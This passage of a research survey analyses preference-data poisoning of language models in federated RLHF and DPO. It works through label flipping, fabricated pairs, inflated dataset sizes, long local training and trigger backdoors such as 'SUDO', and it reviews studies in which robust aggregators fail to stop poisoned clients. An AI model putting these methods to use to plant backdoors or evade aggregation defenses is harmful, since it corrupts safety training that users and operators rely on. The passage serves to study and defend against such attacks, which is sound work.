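An attacker who invents pairs is not limited to the feature differences already in the dataset. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) assume that the attacker can find answers with any feature difference it likes. Under that assumption, the attack on a linear reward model is a single invented comparison, repeated as often as necessary.

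A fabricated comparison is most effective when its margin is moderate. At the target model, an added pair with margin m contributes m/(1 + e^m) along the direction the attacker needs. This contribution peaks at about 0.278 when m is about 1.28, where the target model prefers the marked answer 78% of the time. At larger margins, the target model already prefers the marked answer so strongly that the pair contributes less.

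Adding a pair has less effect than flipping one, because the honest vote stays in the data. Suppose 1,000 people compare A and B, and 800 choose A. An attacker can create a tie by flipping 300 of those votes or by adding 600 new votes for B. In this simple case, the number of votes the attacker needs grows in proportion to the honest data. The upper bounds of Nika and colleagues also grow with the clean dataset. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* cites them as showing that an attacker needs a number of pairs proportional to the clean data, but an upper bound shows only that this many pairs are enough. Their lower bound for DPO does not grow with the clean data and is uninformative for large datasets.

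Nika and colleagues also suggest that DPO resists poisoning better than RLHF when the target policy is far from the reference policy. This comparison relies on the same lower bound, so it applies only when the clean dataset is small or the target is very far from the reference. The assumption that suitable text exists for any feature difference is also strong.

### Ten clients, two of them malicious

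In the first illustration, ten clients hold equal amounts of data, all comparing answers A and B. Honest users prefer A 80% of the time. Two of the clients are malicious and flip all their labels, so A wins only 20% of their comparisons. The reward is linear, so averaging the clients' weights also averages their margins.

Pooled training adds up the votes, so A's share falls to (8 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.2)/10 = 68%. The best-fitting margin is the logarithm of the odds, so it falls from log(0.8/0.2) = 1.386 to log(0.68/0.32) = 0.754. A fifth of the clients have removed nearly half of the margin, but A is still ahead.

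If each client trains until its own margin stops changing, federated averaging does slightly better against plain flipping than pooling the votes. Honest clients reach a margin of 1.386 and malicious ones reach −1.386, and the average is 0.6 × 1.386 = 0.832.

Now let the two malicious clients fabricate their data and always mark B as preferred. Pooled training can absorb this. A's share is 64% and the margin is 0.575. A client that trains alone on unanimous votes, however, has no finite optimum, since any margin can be improved by making it more extreme. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) shows that this holds for DPO at any finite β, so the usual penalty for leaving the reference policy does not stop it. If the two malicious clients reach a margin of −6, the average becomes

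(8 × 1.386 − 2 × 6)/10 = −0.091,

and the shared model now prefers B, although 64% of all votes are for A.

A client would learn a margin of −6 from data with 99.75% of votes for B. The difference between 99.75% and 100% is negligible in a pool of votes but decides the result in an average of margins, because margins grow without limit as votes approach unanimity.

Unlike in the example, honest clients in real datasets often have unanimous data too, because most prompts appear only once, so their margins would also keep growing. The quadratic penalty that both theoretical papers add limits this growth, as does stopping training after a set length.

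### How local training amplifies the attack

A malicious client's effect on the shared margin depends on how long it trains between averaging rounds. The table continues the example with two clients that always mark B. It assumes small steps of equal size, the same amount of training for all ten clients, and enough rounds for the shared margin to settle. The length of local training is the number of steps times the step size.

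| Length of local training per round | Malicious client's margin after training | Shared margin | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One very small step | 0.57 | 0.57 | 64% |
| 10 | −2.07 | 0.59 | 64% |
| 100 | −4.57 | 0.20 | 55% |
| 400 | −5.98 | −0.09 | 48% |
| 1,000 | −6.90 | −0.27 | 43% |

Short local training is harmless here. At a training length of 10, the shared margin is slightly better than in pooled training, because honest clients also get closer to their own optimum before the server averages. Longer training helps only the attacker, since the honest clients have already reached 1.386 and stay there. The preference reverses at a length of about 260. Each further unit of margin takes the attacker about 2.7 times as long as the last, so a malicious client that follows a short training schedule cannot reach −6.

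The effect is an extreme case of a known problem with honest clients. *Local Adaptivity in Federated Learning* (2021) reports that, for quadratic losses and τ local steps of size η, averaging settles at a distance of order η(τ − 1) from the true optimum, so the error vanishes with one step. *Faster to the Wrong Answer* (2026) analyzes how the error depends on differences between clients, including in curvature, which is how quickly a client's gradient changes as the model changes. In the table, the malicious clients' loss gets flatter as the margin falls, while the honest clients' loss keeps a clear minimum.

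A client that controls its software can also train for longer than the others. Averaging models after unequal numbers of steps optimizes a different objective from the intended one, and *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization* (2020) shows that the two can be arbitrarily different. That paper considers imbalances caused by differences in device speed, but an attacker can create the same imbalance deliberately by running more steps.

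If nine honest clients each upload a margin of 1.386, a single Byzantine client can set the average to −1.386 by uploading −26.3. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) gives the general formula and notes that the attacker would normally have to estimate the other clients' uploads.

### From the reward to the policy

One has to convert a change in the reward margin into probabilities to judge its effect on behavior. In the optimal policy for RLHF or DPO, the log-odds of A over B equal the reference policy's log-odds plus the margin divided by β, so β = 0.1 multiplies the margin by ten. The table assumes that A and B are equally likely under the reference policy.

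| Case | Reward margin | Log-odds of A over B | Odds of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.386 | 13.86 | about 1,000,000 to 1 |
| Two clients flip, pooled training | 0.754 | 7.54 | about 1,900 to 1 |
| Two clients flip, averaged local margins | 0.832 | 8.32 | about 4,100 to 1 |
| Two clients always mark B and reach −6 | −0.091 | −0.91 | 1 to 2.5 |

Flipping alone would be nearly invisible to users, because the model would still write A practically every time even though the attack had removed almost half of the reward margin. In the last row, the tiny negative margin makes B 2.5 times as likely as A. A low β makes the policy strongly favor whichever answer has the higher reward, so most of the damage comes when the margin crosses zero.

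This holds only when the reference policy is neutral. Suppose it strongly favors B, with log-odds of −10 for A, as an uncensored model might favor complying with a harmful request over refusing. Without an attack, the log-odds become 13.86 − 10 = 3.86, and the model chooses A 98% of the time. When two clients flip labels in pooled training, the log-odds become 7.54 − 10 = −2.46, and the model chooses B 92% of the time. The reward model still ranks A first and most votes still favor A, but the reward margin is now too small to offset the reference policy's bias toward B. A server that only checked whether the reward model ranked the answers correctly would miss this.

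### Why rare topics are exposed

In the examples so far, every honest client had an opinion on A and B. But many subjects interest only a few users, and on those subjects the malicious fraction δ understates the attacker's influence.

For the second illustration, take 100 equal clients, 5 of them malicious. Only 4 honest clients have comparisons on some rare topic, again with 80% for A. Each malicious client holds as many comparisons on the topic as each of those 4 and flips them all. Assume also that the topic has its own features, so that training on other subjects does not affect it. A's share on the topic is

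(4 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2)/9 = 46.7%.

If all 95 honest clients had data on the topic, the same attack would leave A with 77%. Here, the attacker controls 5% of all clients but 56% of those with data on the topic. With β = 0.1 and a neutral reference policy, the model would choose B nearly four times as often as A. If the attackers fabricated unanimous votes for B instead of flipping labels, three of them would be enough to give B a majority, leaving A with 45.7%.

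The other 91 clients delay the result on this topic but do not change it. They upload no change to the topic's features, so averaging shrinks the movement in each round to 9% of what the nine interested clients alone would produce. If the nine train fully each time, the shared margin gets 99% of the way to its final value in about 50 rounds.

A real language model shares features between topics, so honest training on related topics may offer some protection. How much it offers in preference training is unknown. The closest evidence comes from federated instruction tuning, where Al Mamun and colleagues produced targeted refusals. As the malicious share rose from 1% to 20% under data poisoning, the model's general helpfulness score fell only from 4.19 to 4.15, so the attack would hardly have shown up in a test of overall quality.

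### Dataset sizes, sampling and repeated rounds

An attacker with few clients can increase each one's weight by overstating its dataset size. *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2021) calls this a "weight attack." In the ten-client example with flipped labels and fully trained margins, the shared margin drops from 0.832 to exactly zero if the two malicious clients claim four times their true number of pairs, and to −0.154 if they claim five times.

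In *UA-FedRec* (2022), an attack on federated news recommendation, malicious clients report the average size plus up to four standard deviations. On one dataset, the average was about 3 and the standard deviation 3, so an attacker could report 15, almost five times the average. That claim need not stand out, because the largest honest client had a size of 62.

A malicious client can gain more influence by padding its dataset with invented or copied pairs than by lying about the dataset's size. If each client makes a fixed number of passes over its data, a client with twice the pairs takes twice the steps, and the server also doubles its weight. *FedShuffle* (2022) shows that, for simple quadratic losses and small steps, a client's influence is proportional to the square of its dataset size. Two label-flipping clients would then need only twice the usual number of pairs each to balance eight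 honest ones. Once all clients train to their own optimum, the extra steps stop adding influence and only the server's weighting matters.

Client sampling makes an attacker's share vary from round to round. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) describes the weights as effectively changing over time, depending on which clients are active. Suppose the server draws two of the ten clients per round, both train fully, and malicious clients flip their labels. In 62% of rounds both clients are honest and the margin is 1.386. In 36% one is honest and one is malicious, and the margin is 0. In the remaining 2% both are malicious and the margin is −1.386. The average over rounds is still 0.832, but the model that users get depends on which clients took part in the last round. With shorter local training, the swings are smaller because each round moves the model less.

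Client sampling matters more for rare topics. If the server draws 10 of the 100 clients in the second illustration, 28% of rounds include at least one attacker and none of the 4 honest clients with data on the topic. Another 21% include at least one of those honest clients and no attackers.

The effect of a poisoned preference levels off over repeated rounds because honest clients push back harder as the shared margin falls. When the two flipping clients have brought A's share down to 68% with single local steps, the eight honest clients push it up with a total strength of 8 × (0.80 − 0.68) = 0.96, and the malicious clients push it down with 2 × (0.68 − 0.20) = 0.96. These updates cancel, so the share stays at 68% for as long as the attack continues.

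If the attackers leave, the honest clients' updates repair the model. According to *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems*, the distortion from a single Byzantine upload should last only a few rounds, perhaps just one, given many clients and a good method of selecting them. This depends on honest clients having data that contradict the attack. On the rare topic, only four clients have such data, and 65% of rounds would include none of them. If those four stopped taking part, later training would not correct the reversed preference.

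## How few poisoned preferences are enough when all the data are pooled?

In experiments that pooled all the preferences in one dataset, flipping about 0.5% of the preference pairs can be enough to plant a hidden trigger that makes a language model comply with harmful requests. Making a model harmful without a trigger took at least 25% of the pairs. These figures, like the others below, are shares of pairs in pooled data. The share of clients an attacker would need to supply those pairs can be much smaller or larger.

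### The first experiments

An annotator who can only flip labels can still make a model more expensive to run. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) flipped 5% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of judgments about which of two answers is less harmful, and trained LLaMA-7B on the result to make it write longer answers. The method, RankPoison, considers only pairs whose preferred answer is the shorter one. It keeps those whose two answers get almost equal scores from a clean reward model, so that the flips do little damage to safety training, and then flips the labels of the pairs with the largest difference in length.

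With RankPoison, the average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens, and 73% of answers were longer than the clean model's. When Wang and colleagues instead flipped a random 5% from the pairs with a shorter preferred answer, the average was 74 tokens and 57% of answers were longer. Random flips also raised the share of harmful answers from 7.4% to 13.7%, while RankPoison raised it to 9.9%. Careful selection therefore made the attack both stronger and harder to notice. In another version, they flipped only pairs whose question contained "How." The model then gave longer answers to 70% of questions that began with "How" and to 54% of other questions.

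In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) let the attacker write new answers to make a model praise or criticize one of six targets, including Coca Cola, Pfizer and refugees, without any trigger. They had another language model rewrite good answers to mention the target, then added 3,500 poisoned pairs to the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (1%) or 2,000 to the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF (4.6%). They tested the attack on FLAN-T5 with 11 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, the model generated 32 answers per prompt and was trained on the one that the reward model scored highest.

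An attack counted as successful if the mentions the attacker wanted increased over the rounds and reached at least 10% of test prompts, and 18 of 24 attacks succeeded. Criticism was harder to plant than praise. In 10 of the 12 attempts at praise, the model praised the target in at least 95% of its answers, even when the prompt had nothing to do with the target, which an operator would soon notice.

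The 1% figure understates how much data this attack poisoned, because Baumgärtner and colleagues also poisoned 5.1% of the example answers that the language model trained on before the reward model was used. When a clean reward model ranked the poisoned model's answers, it seldom picked the planted ones until they were in the majority. Baumgärtner and colleagues estimate that poisoning the reward model alone would probably work only if the clean language model already mentioned the target in more than 5.3% of its samples. An attacker in FedBis, who can influence only the selector, would face the same limit.

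### Triggers

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) aimed to train a model that refuses harmful requests unless the prompt ends with "SUDO." They took the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, added the word to some prompts and flipped the labels of those pairs. Poisoning 0.5% of the data, or about 212 pairs, lowered the reward model's accuracy on prompts with the trigger from 75% to 44% and left its accuracy on ordinary prompts unchanged.

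Getting the trigger into the language model was harder. For models with up to 13 billion parameters, the attacker had to poison about 5% of the preferences for the trigger to survive proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning stage. A smaller share was enough if training made more passes over the data or if the attack covered a single topic, such as murder. The attack also relied on the PPO stage reusing the attacker's prompts, which would not happen in FedBis.

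*Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tested DPO, which has no separate reward model, and found that an attacker who chooses pairs well needs to poison far fewer than one who chooses at random. The experiments used the same 42,537 pairs and three models with about 7 billion parameters each. Triggered flips of randomly chosen pairs took effect at 4% to 5% of the data. The paper reported a similar effect at 0.5% when the poisoned pairs were those to which a clean DPO model gave the largest reward margins.

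That result depends on long training and on how the effect is measured. For Llama 2, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of triggered answers from 1 to 5. After five passes over the data, the rating was 3.42 with 0.5% selected flips, 2.26 with 0.5% random flips and 2.93 with 5% random flips. After two passes, the rating with selected flips was 2.09, barely above the 1.99 for random ones. When a clean reward model scored the answers instead, 0.5% selected flips after five passes had little more than half the effect of 5% random flips.

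Without a trigger, the attack had to flip 25% of the labels, selecting which ones, to match the effect of flipping 50% at random. Flipping half the labels at random leaves no majority for either kind of answer, so the model can no longer learn from the dataset which is better.

### Larger models are not reliably safer

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) repeated one attack on 22 models trained with DPO, using the sentence "What do you think?" as the trigger. To insert a name or topic (Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration), they poisoned 3% of HH-RLHF. To make answers worse, they poisoned 5% of UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates answers separately for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. The table gives average results for three model families. Insertion is the percentage-point increase in answers that mention the target, and the quality drop is in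 points on a reward model's scale.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Insertion | Quality drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.5 | 8.0 | 16.3 |
| | 3 | 15.7 | 27.4 |
| | 7 | 31.0 | 27.6 |
| | 14 | 78.3 | 30.9 |
| | 32 | 54.0 | 33.5 |
| Llama-2 | 7 | 66.9 | 20.2 |
| | 13 | 12.0 | 24.0 |
| Yi-1.5 | 6 | 2.3 | 24.1 |
| | 9 | 0.7 | 26.9 |

Model size has no consistent effect on insertion, but the quality drop grows with size in all three families, and also in OLMo, Gemma-2 and Qwen-1.5, perhaps partly because better models have more quality to lose. Helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points across the 22 models, but honesty never fell by more than 12.

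The trigger made a larger difference than the model. With the same share of poisoned data, mentions of Tesla in Llama-3-8B's answers rose by 5.6 points when the trigger was "What do you think?", 6.7 points when it was "please", and 96.6 points when it was "SUDO". Fu and colleagues observe that triggers that don't fit the surrounding text tend to work best. Text similar to a trigger can also have the same effect. When the triggers were "Current year: 2024" and "Current year: 2025", answers were about as unhelpful for 2026 and 2027, which never appeared in training.

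### The share of poisoned pairs and their number

Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoned share r from 0.01% to 5% and fitted the frequency f of the inserted name with a formula of the form log f = ar + b. For Tesla in Llama-3-8B, they got

log f = 143.37r − 7.41.

This gives a frequency of 0.06% without poison, 0.07% at a share of 0.1%, 0.25% at 1% and 4.5% at 3%. Each added percentage point multiplies the frequency by about four. The formula implies that very small shares do almost nothing, although Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can change behavior substantially. The formula is also only a rough guide, since for Trump in the same model the fit predicts an impossible frequency of 189% at a share of 3%. For Tesla in Qwen-1.5-14B it predicts 6.5%, while the measured increase on the benchmark was 65 points.

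The dataset stayed the same size in that test, so the number of poisoned pairs rose with their share. Hillel and colleagues varied the two separately in their attack by a single user who can only write prompts and vote. Their main experiments trained Zephyr-7B with KTO on 2,000 examples, 200 of them from the attacker. Afterwards the model picked the false statement about an invented animal in up to 65% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 5% before, and fake financial news in 81%, compared with 34%. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed. The coin-flip prompts help because they make the true and false answers about equally likely. The user can't upvote an answer the model never writes, and upvoting one it always writes changes the model little.

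Diluting the attack barely weakened it. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the fake news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues concluded that success depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples, probably because ordinary feedback on other subjects does not counteract them.

The finding is weaker for free-form answers. The model wrote insecure code in 60% of programs, but its open-ended answers about the invented animal or the news reverted to those it gave before the attack. Getting false answers in 16% of cases took 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000. With DPO instead of KTO, the false choice appeared in only 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open ones, although Hillel and colleagues describe the effects as comparable. One user's votes can change the model for everyone, but so far the large effects come from KTO, and for invented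 facts and news they come from multiple-choice questions.

### The same effect from fewer flips

An attacker who sees the whole dataset can often get the same effect with fewer flips. According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, each flip adds a fixed vector to the gradient, so sets of flips whose vectors have the same sum have the same effect. For example, flipping one pair with feature difference (1, 1) does the same as flipping two pairs with differences (1, 0) and (0, 1). In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) use linear programming to find a smaller set of flips that can replace those of any existing attack. A large dataset offers more substitutes, and in their synthetic tests the number of flips fell once there were about five times as many pairs as features.

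One method for reducing the number of flipped labels started from RankPoison with 5% of labels flipped and was tested on three models trained with DPO. It needed 8% to 13% fewer flips on the 73,907 pairs of PKU-SafeRLHF and 20% to 30% fewer on the 160,800 pairs of HH-RLHF, but no fewer on a dataset of 3,820 pairs. Part of the reduction on HH-RLHF came from weakening the attack. Phi-3.5-mini, the smallest model, wrote answers 55% longer than normal under the original attack but only 27% longer under the one with fewer flips. Flipping 3.5% of labels instead of 5% is useful to an attacker, but a trigger reduces the number of poisoned labels needed much more.

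### Is RLHF or DPO easier to poison?

In theory DPO looks more resistant, but the result depends on a detail of the analysis. Nika and colleagues consider an attacker who writes the entire dataset with a target policy in mind. Let θ† and θ_μ be the parameters of the target and the reference policy, and ω† the reward weights that lead RLHF to the target. If we ignore the small error that the attacker can tolerate, the number of pairs is about

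- λ‖θ† − θ_μ‖² / 0.278 for DPO,
- at most λ‖ω†‖² / 0.278 for RLHF.

If the reward and the policy use the same features, ω† equals β(θ† − θ_μ). The RLHF figure is then β² times the DPO figure, or a hundredth of it at β = 0.1. The difference comes from a quadratic penalty of strength λ that the analysis adds to both losses. The penalty pulls the reward weights toward zero in RLHF and the policy toward the reference in DPO. Standard DPO has no such penalty, and without it this argument gives DPO no advantage.

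If the attacker adds poisoned pairs to clean data, the lower bound on the number needed to attack DPO falls by the number of clean pairs. With λ = 1 and the 42,537 pairs that Pathmanathan and colleagues used, the bound is above zero only if the target is more than about 109 units from the reference policy.

Experiments suggest the opposite when an attacker can select which pairs to poison. Adding a trigger to randomly chosen pairs and flipping their labels required poisoning about 4% to 5% of the data under both PPO and DPO, but selecting the pairs reduced this to 0.5% for DPO. Rando and Tramèr had found that selecting the pairs with the largest reward differences was no better than random choice for poisoning a reward model. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that the two stages of RLHF provide some protection.

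A model trained with DPO can also learn to rank poisoned answers higher without producing them often. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the preference pairs favored answers with a negative stance toward AI. After training, both test models ranked the poisoned answer higher in nearly all of those pairs, but the attack succeeded on only 30% of new prompts for a Pythia model and 7% for a Qwen model. This is probably because DPO rewards a gap between two answers, which the model can widen by making the rejected answer less likely rather than the preferred one more likely. The model's ranking of the poisoned pairs is therefore a misleading measure of a DPO attack's success.

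*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that attackers have no preference labels to flip in group relative policy optimization (GRPO) when a fixed rule scores the model's answers. They can still poison GRPO if untrusted machines generate those answers, which would be a natural arrangement in federated training.

### Why triggers and narrow aims need so little

Suppose a model learns a margin m in favor of refusing on ordinary prompts and a margin m + t when a trigger is present. Honest pairs do not contain the trigger, so only the poisoned pairs train t, and they push it down until m + t is negative and the model complies. Rando and Tramèr's 212 poisoned pairs were only 0.5% of the dataset, but they were the only pairs that contained the trigger, "SUDO."

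Without the trigger, the same 212 flips would act on m, and more than 42,000 honest pairs would counteract them. To reverse m, the attacker has to outweigh those honest pairs, which explains why causing general harmfulness required poisoning 25% to 50% of the data.

In this simple model, how far t moves in one pass depends on the number of poisoned pairs, not the number of unrelated clean ones, and t moves further with every pass. That would also explain why dilution did so little in the tests by Hillel and colleagues and why longer training made triggers stronger. "Please" may be a poor trigger because it also appears in honest prompts, whose labels also affect t.

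An attack without a trigger can also need few poisoned preferences if honest labels contain little information about its aim. The PKU-SafeRLHF annotators judged harm, not length, so few of their votes counted against longer answers. Similarly, honest annotators rarely have to choose between an answer that mentions Coca Cola and one that doesn't. But when all users hold clear and consistent opinions on a question, an attacker has to contribute a large share of the votes on it.

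### From a share of pairs to a share of clients

A share of pairs converts to a share of clients only if we know how many pairs each client holds. Let q be the poisoned share of all pairs, δ the malicious fraction of clients, s the average size of a malicious client's dataset divided by that of an honest one, and p the share of its own pairs that a malicious client poisons. Then

q = δsp / (δs + 1 − δ), or equivalently δ = q / (q + s(p − q)).

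If all clients have datasets of equal size and the malicious clients poison all their pairs, δ equals q. The table shows how far δ and q can differ when p = 1.

| Attack in pooled data | Share of pairs | Share of clients, equal datasets | Malicious datasets 5 times as large | Malicious datasets one fifth as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger, DPO, selected flips | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 2.5% |
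| Trigger, PPO, random flips | 5% | 5% | 1.0% | 21% |
| No trigger, DPO, selected flips | 25% | 25% | 6.3% | 63% |
| No trigger, DPO, random flips | 50% | 50% | 17% | 83% |

Real clients can hold very different amounts of data. In the summarization data of Wu and colleagues, the largest client held 14% of all pairs. It could poison 5% of the total by corrupting 36% of its own data, and 0.5% by corrupting less than 4%. For phones, Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.1% of clients the most that could practically be malicious. At that share, attackers would need datasets about five times the honest average to reach 0.5% of the pairs, and more than 50 times the average to reach 5%. A cap on dataset size would rule out the latter.

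These conversions exactly describe influence on the model only if the server weights clients by dataset size and each client takes one gradient step per round. If all clients have equal weight, a larger dataset does not give a client a larger share of the average, and the relevant figure is δp.

### Selection and averaging in the federated setting

A malicious client cannot search other clients' pairs for the best ones to flip, so it cannot run the linear program of Kusaka and colleagues, which needs the features of every pair. Selection is also of little use when a client has few pairs to choose from. In the question-answering data of Wu and colleagues, an average client holds 0.5% of the pairs, so it would have to flip all of them to poison 0.5% of the pooled data. For attackers who only flip labels, the results for random flips are therefore a better guide to what a few clients can do.

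Two other requirements are easier to meet in federated training than in pooled training. The selective attack on DPO needs a model that can score pairs, which a crowdworker would not normally have. Whenever the server picks a federated client, that client receives the shared model and can use it to rank its own pairs. A client that controls its dataset could also write pairs like those in *Best-of-Venom* or PoisonBench without seeing anyone else's data, and add a trigger to as many prompts as it likes.

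Averaging dilutes what one client contributes in a round, but a trigger can build up over many rounds. If a server draws five of 200 equally weighted clients per round for 500 rounds, a single malicious client takes part about 12 times. If that client trains t all the way to its target each time and honest clients leave t unchanged, each appearance closes a fifth of the remaining gap, and after 12 appearances t has moved 93% of the way. This calculation is idealized. In a real network, honest updates could erode the trigger between appearances, since the parameters that encode it also serve other purposes.

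If an attack has no trigger, honest clients restore the shared margin in the rounds between malicious updates. Dilution is therefore a real obstacle, unless a client whose fabricated votes are unanimous trains locally for long enough to reach an extreme margin.

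## What have experiments with poisoned clients shown?

No published experiment appears to have tested deliberate attacks on preference data with a language model and several ways of averaging the clients' updates. The closest used federated DPO on data that was 40% harmful. The resulting model complied with nearly three times as many direct harmful requests as before, but no client was trying to attack it. Experiments with deliberate attackers come from federated instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. In those with language models, one to three malicious clients in ten could make the shared model refuse a chosen topic or comply with harmful requests, and robust aggregators usually made little difference.

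### Federated DPO on partly harmful data

Zhu and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that already refuses most direct harmful requests, and trained it with FedDPO and plain averaging. The server drew two of ten clients in each of 100 rounds. About 60% of the roughly 16,000 prompts were ordinary instructions, each with a good and a bad answer. The rest were harmful. Some came from HH-RLHF with the labels flipped, and others were fabricated preferences that paired prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test of refusals, with answers that comply.

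The table shows the share of prompts the model complied with. AdvBench consists of direct harmful requests. TAP is a program that repeatedly rewrites a harmful request until the model complies, and the DAN prompts embed requests in long role-play instructions. XSTest contains unsafe prompts and harmless ones that sound dangerous.

| Test | Before training | After poisoned FedDPO |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 10.8% | 30.8% |
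| TAP | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| DAN prompts | 83.6% | 78.5% |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 24.0% | 44.0% |
| XSTest, safe prompts | 92.8% | 97.2% |

The model became more compliant in general, including with harmless requests, so an operator who tested only for excessive refusals would have seen an improvement. The TAP result is weak evidence, because the test used only 100 questions and a rise of ten points could be chance. The fall on the DAN prompts is less likely to be chance, because that test used 1,405 prompts. A run with Zhu and colleagues' own defense scored even lower, at 74.8%, so further training of any kind may have made the model less responsive to role-play.

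Not all of the rise in compliance with AdvBench requests, from 10.8% to 30.8%, can safely be attributed to the poisoned pairs, because the first figure is for the model before any federated training. The right comparison would be the same model after FedDPO on clean data. A partial substitute is a run in which a classifier on each client discarded the pairs it flagged as harmful. The model still complied with 25.6% of the requests in that run. Either the classifier missed many harmful pairs, or training on ordinary instructions weakens refusals by itself.

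A second run started from the base version of the model, which has had no training to refuse and complied with 62.8% of AdvBench requests. FedDPO on clean data lowered that to about 16%, while FedDPO on the poisoned data lowered it only to 58.7%, so the harmful pairs prevented nearly all of the improvement. This comparison is cleaner than the more prominent result for the Instruct model and provides stronger evidence. The damage is also different, because the poisoned data kept a model from becoming safe rather than making a safe model harmful.

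Poisoned training also made the model less truthful. It scored 33.9% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, compared with 45.8% after clean training. Scores for general knowledge and school mathematics fell by only two to three points. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the toxic data contained made-up or deceptive statements.

The experiment leaves the questions about attackers open. Zhu and colleagues tested only one harmful share, 40%, and one aggregation rule, federated averaging. Every client holds a mixture of good and harmful data, so there is no malicious fraction in the usual sense, and a rule that excludes outlying clients would have had none to exclude. To cause general harm in pooled data, Pathmanathan and colleagues needed to flip 25% of the data when they selected the examples and 50% when they chose them at random. The 40% share lies between these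 two figures, so the result does not show whether a few clients could have the same effect.

If an attack uses a trigger, it may work with a much smaller share of poisoned data, spread thinly over many clients. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) cites an instruction-tuning study by Zhao and colleagues in which less than 10% of the data was poisoned and the poisoned data was spread over otherwise benign clients. The attack succeeded more than 85% of the time, and defenses designed to detect malicious clients did not catch it.

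### Clients that teach the model to refuse

Al Mamun and colleagues tested deliberate attackers, but their clients trained on example answers instead of preference comparisons. Ten clients trained Llama2-7B for 30 rounds, and all ten took part in every round. Each honest client had 500 general instructions with answers, 3% of which trained the model to refuse harmful requests. Each malicious client had 500 examples designed for the attack.

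The refusal rates given earlier, about 59% and 66% with 10% malicious clients, are averages over four topics. Refusals rose as the malicious fraction increased from 1% to 20%. It is unclear how Al Mamun and colleagues produced fractions below 10%, since a single malicious client among ten is already 10%.

The next experiment compared four defenses when two of ten clients attacked a single topic, the Democratic Party. Multi-Krum averages the updates that lie closest to most of the others. FreqFed converts updates into frequencies and keeps the largest cluster of updates. Mesas removes updates that fail several statistical tests, and AlignIns checks whether an update points in the same direction as the previous round's combined update. The table shows the percentage of questions about the party that the model refused.

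| Defense | Bad data only | Bad data and altered loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 98 |
| Multi-Krum | 92 | 96 |
| FreqFed | 94 | 97 |
| Mesas | 93 | 96 |
| AlignIns | 91 | 94 |

The largest reduction was four points, which could be noise if each figure comes from the usual 100 test prompts. AlignIns may have done some harm, because with an altered loss, the model's general safety score was 85 under AlignIns and 90 with no defense.

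Changing the loss made the attack more precise and slightly stronger. With no defense, the model refused 13% of questions on other topics after data poisoning alone, but only 2% when the attackers also changed the loss. These stray refusals are one of the few signs users might notice, so controlling the training software mainly helps a malicious client make its attack harder to notice.

Two malicious clients in ten is a large fraction, and the attackers probably had even more influence on this topic than that fraction suggests. The honest clients trained on general instructions, few of which likely concerned the Democratic Party, so the attackers would have held most of the data on the subject, as in the earlier example of the rare topic.

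Al Mamun and colleagues report that the same defenses did stop conventional attacks in this setting, both hidden triggers and attempts to make the model comply with harmful requests. They explain the difference by how much a model has to change. Suppose it refuses a question with probability p and the attacker wants it to refuse with probability α. The smallest possible KL divergence from the original model is

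D(α‖p) = α ln(α/p) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/(1 − p)).

Raising the refusal rate from 1% to 90% needs a divergence of about 3.8. Raising the probability of a new answer from one in a million to 90% needs at least 12.1, and more if the relative probabilities of other answers also change. Refusals need less because an aligned model can already produce them and only has to start with "I'm sorry." This argument depends on refusals starting out more likely than the new answer, so it would not apply to an attacker who wants more of something the model already writes often.

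This formula measures changes in outputs, but a server receives changes in weights, so Al Mamun and colleagues also measured how far each client's adapter was from the previous round's shared model. The refusal attackers' adapters were closer to that model than the honest clients' adapters, but the adapters of attackers who taught compliance were not. A defense that excludes the most distant updates would therefore exclude honest clients before refusal attackers.

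A preference pair that ranks a refusal above a helpful answer is meant to cause the same change in behavior. It is unknown whether DPO would produce an equally inconspicuous update. DPO can also widen the gap between the two answers' probabilities by making the helpful answer less likely, which may change the weights differently.

### Clients that teach the model to comply

In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (2024), Ye, Chai and colleagues tested an attack on clients that train on instructions and answers rather than preference comparisons. Seven honest clients trained on ordinary chatbot conversations from either LMSYS-Chat or WildChat, while three malicious clients trained on harmful requests with detailed answers. The harmful data came either from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, or from another language model prompted to write it, so an attacker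 can obtain it without manual work.

An attacker can also train on the rejected answers from a preference dataset such as HH-RLHF. This is close to a label flip, except that the training data leaves out the better answers.

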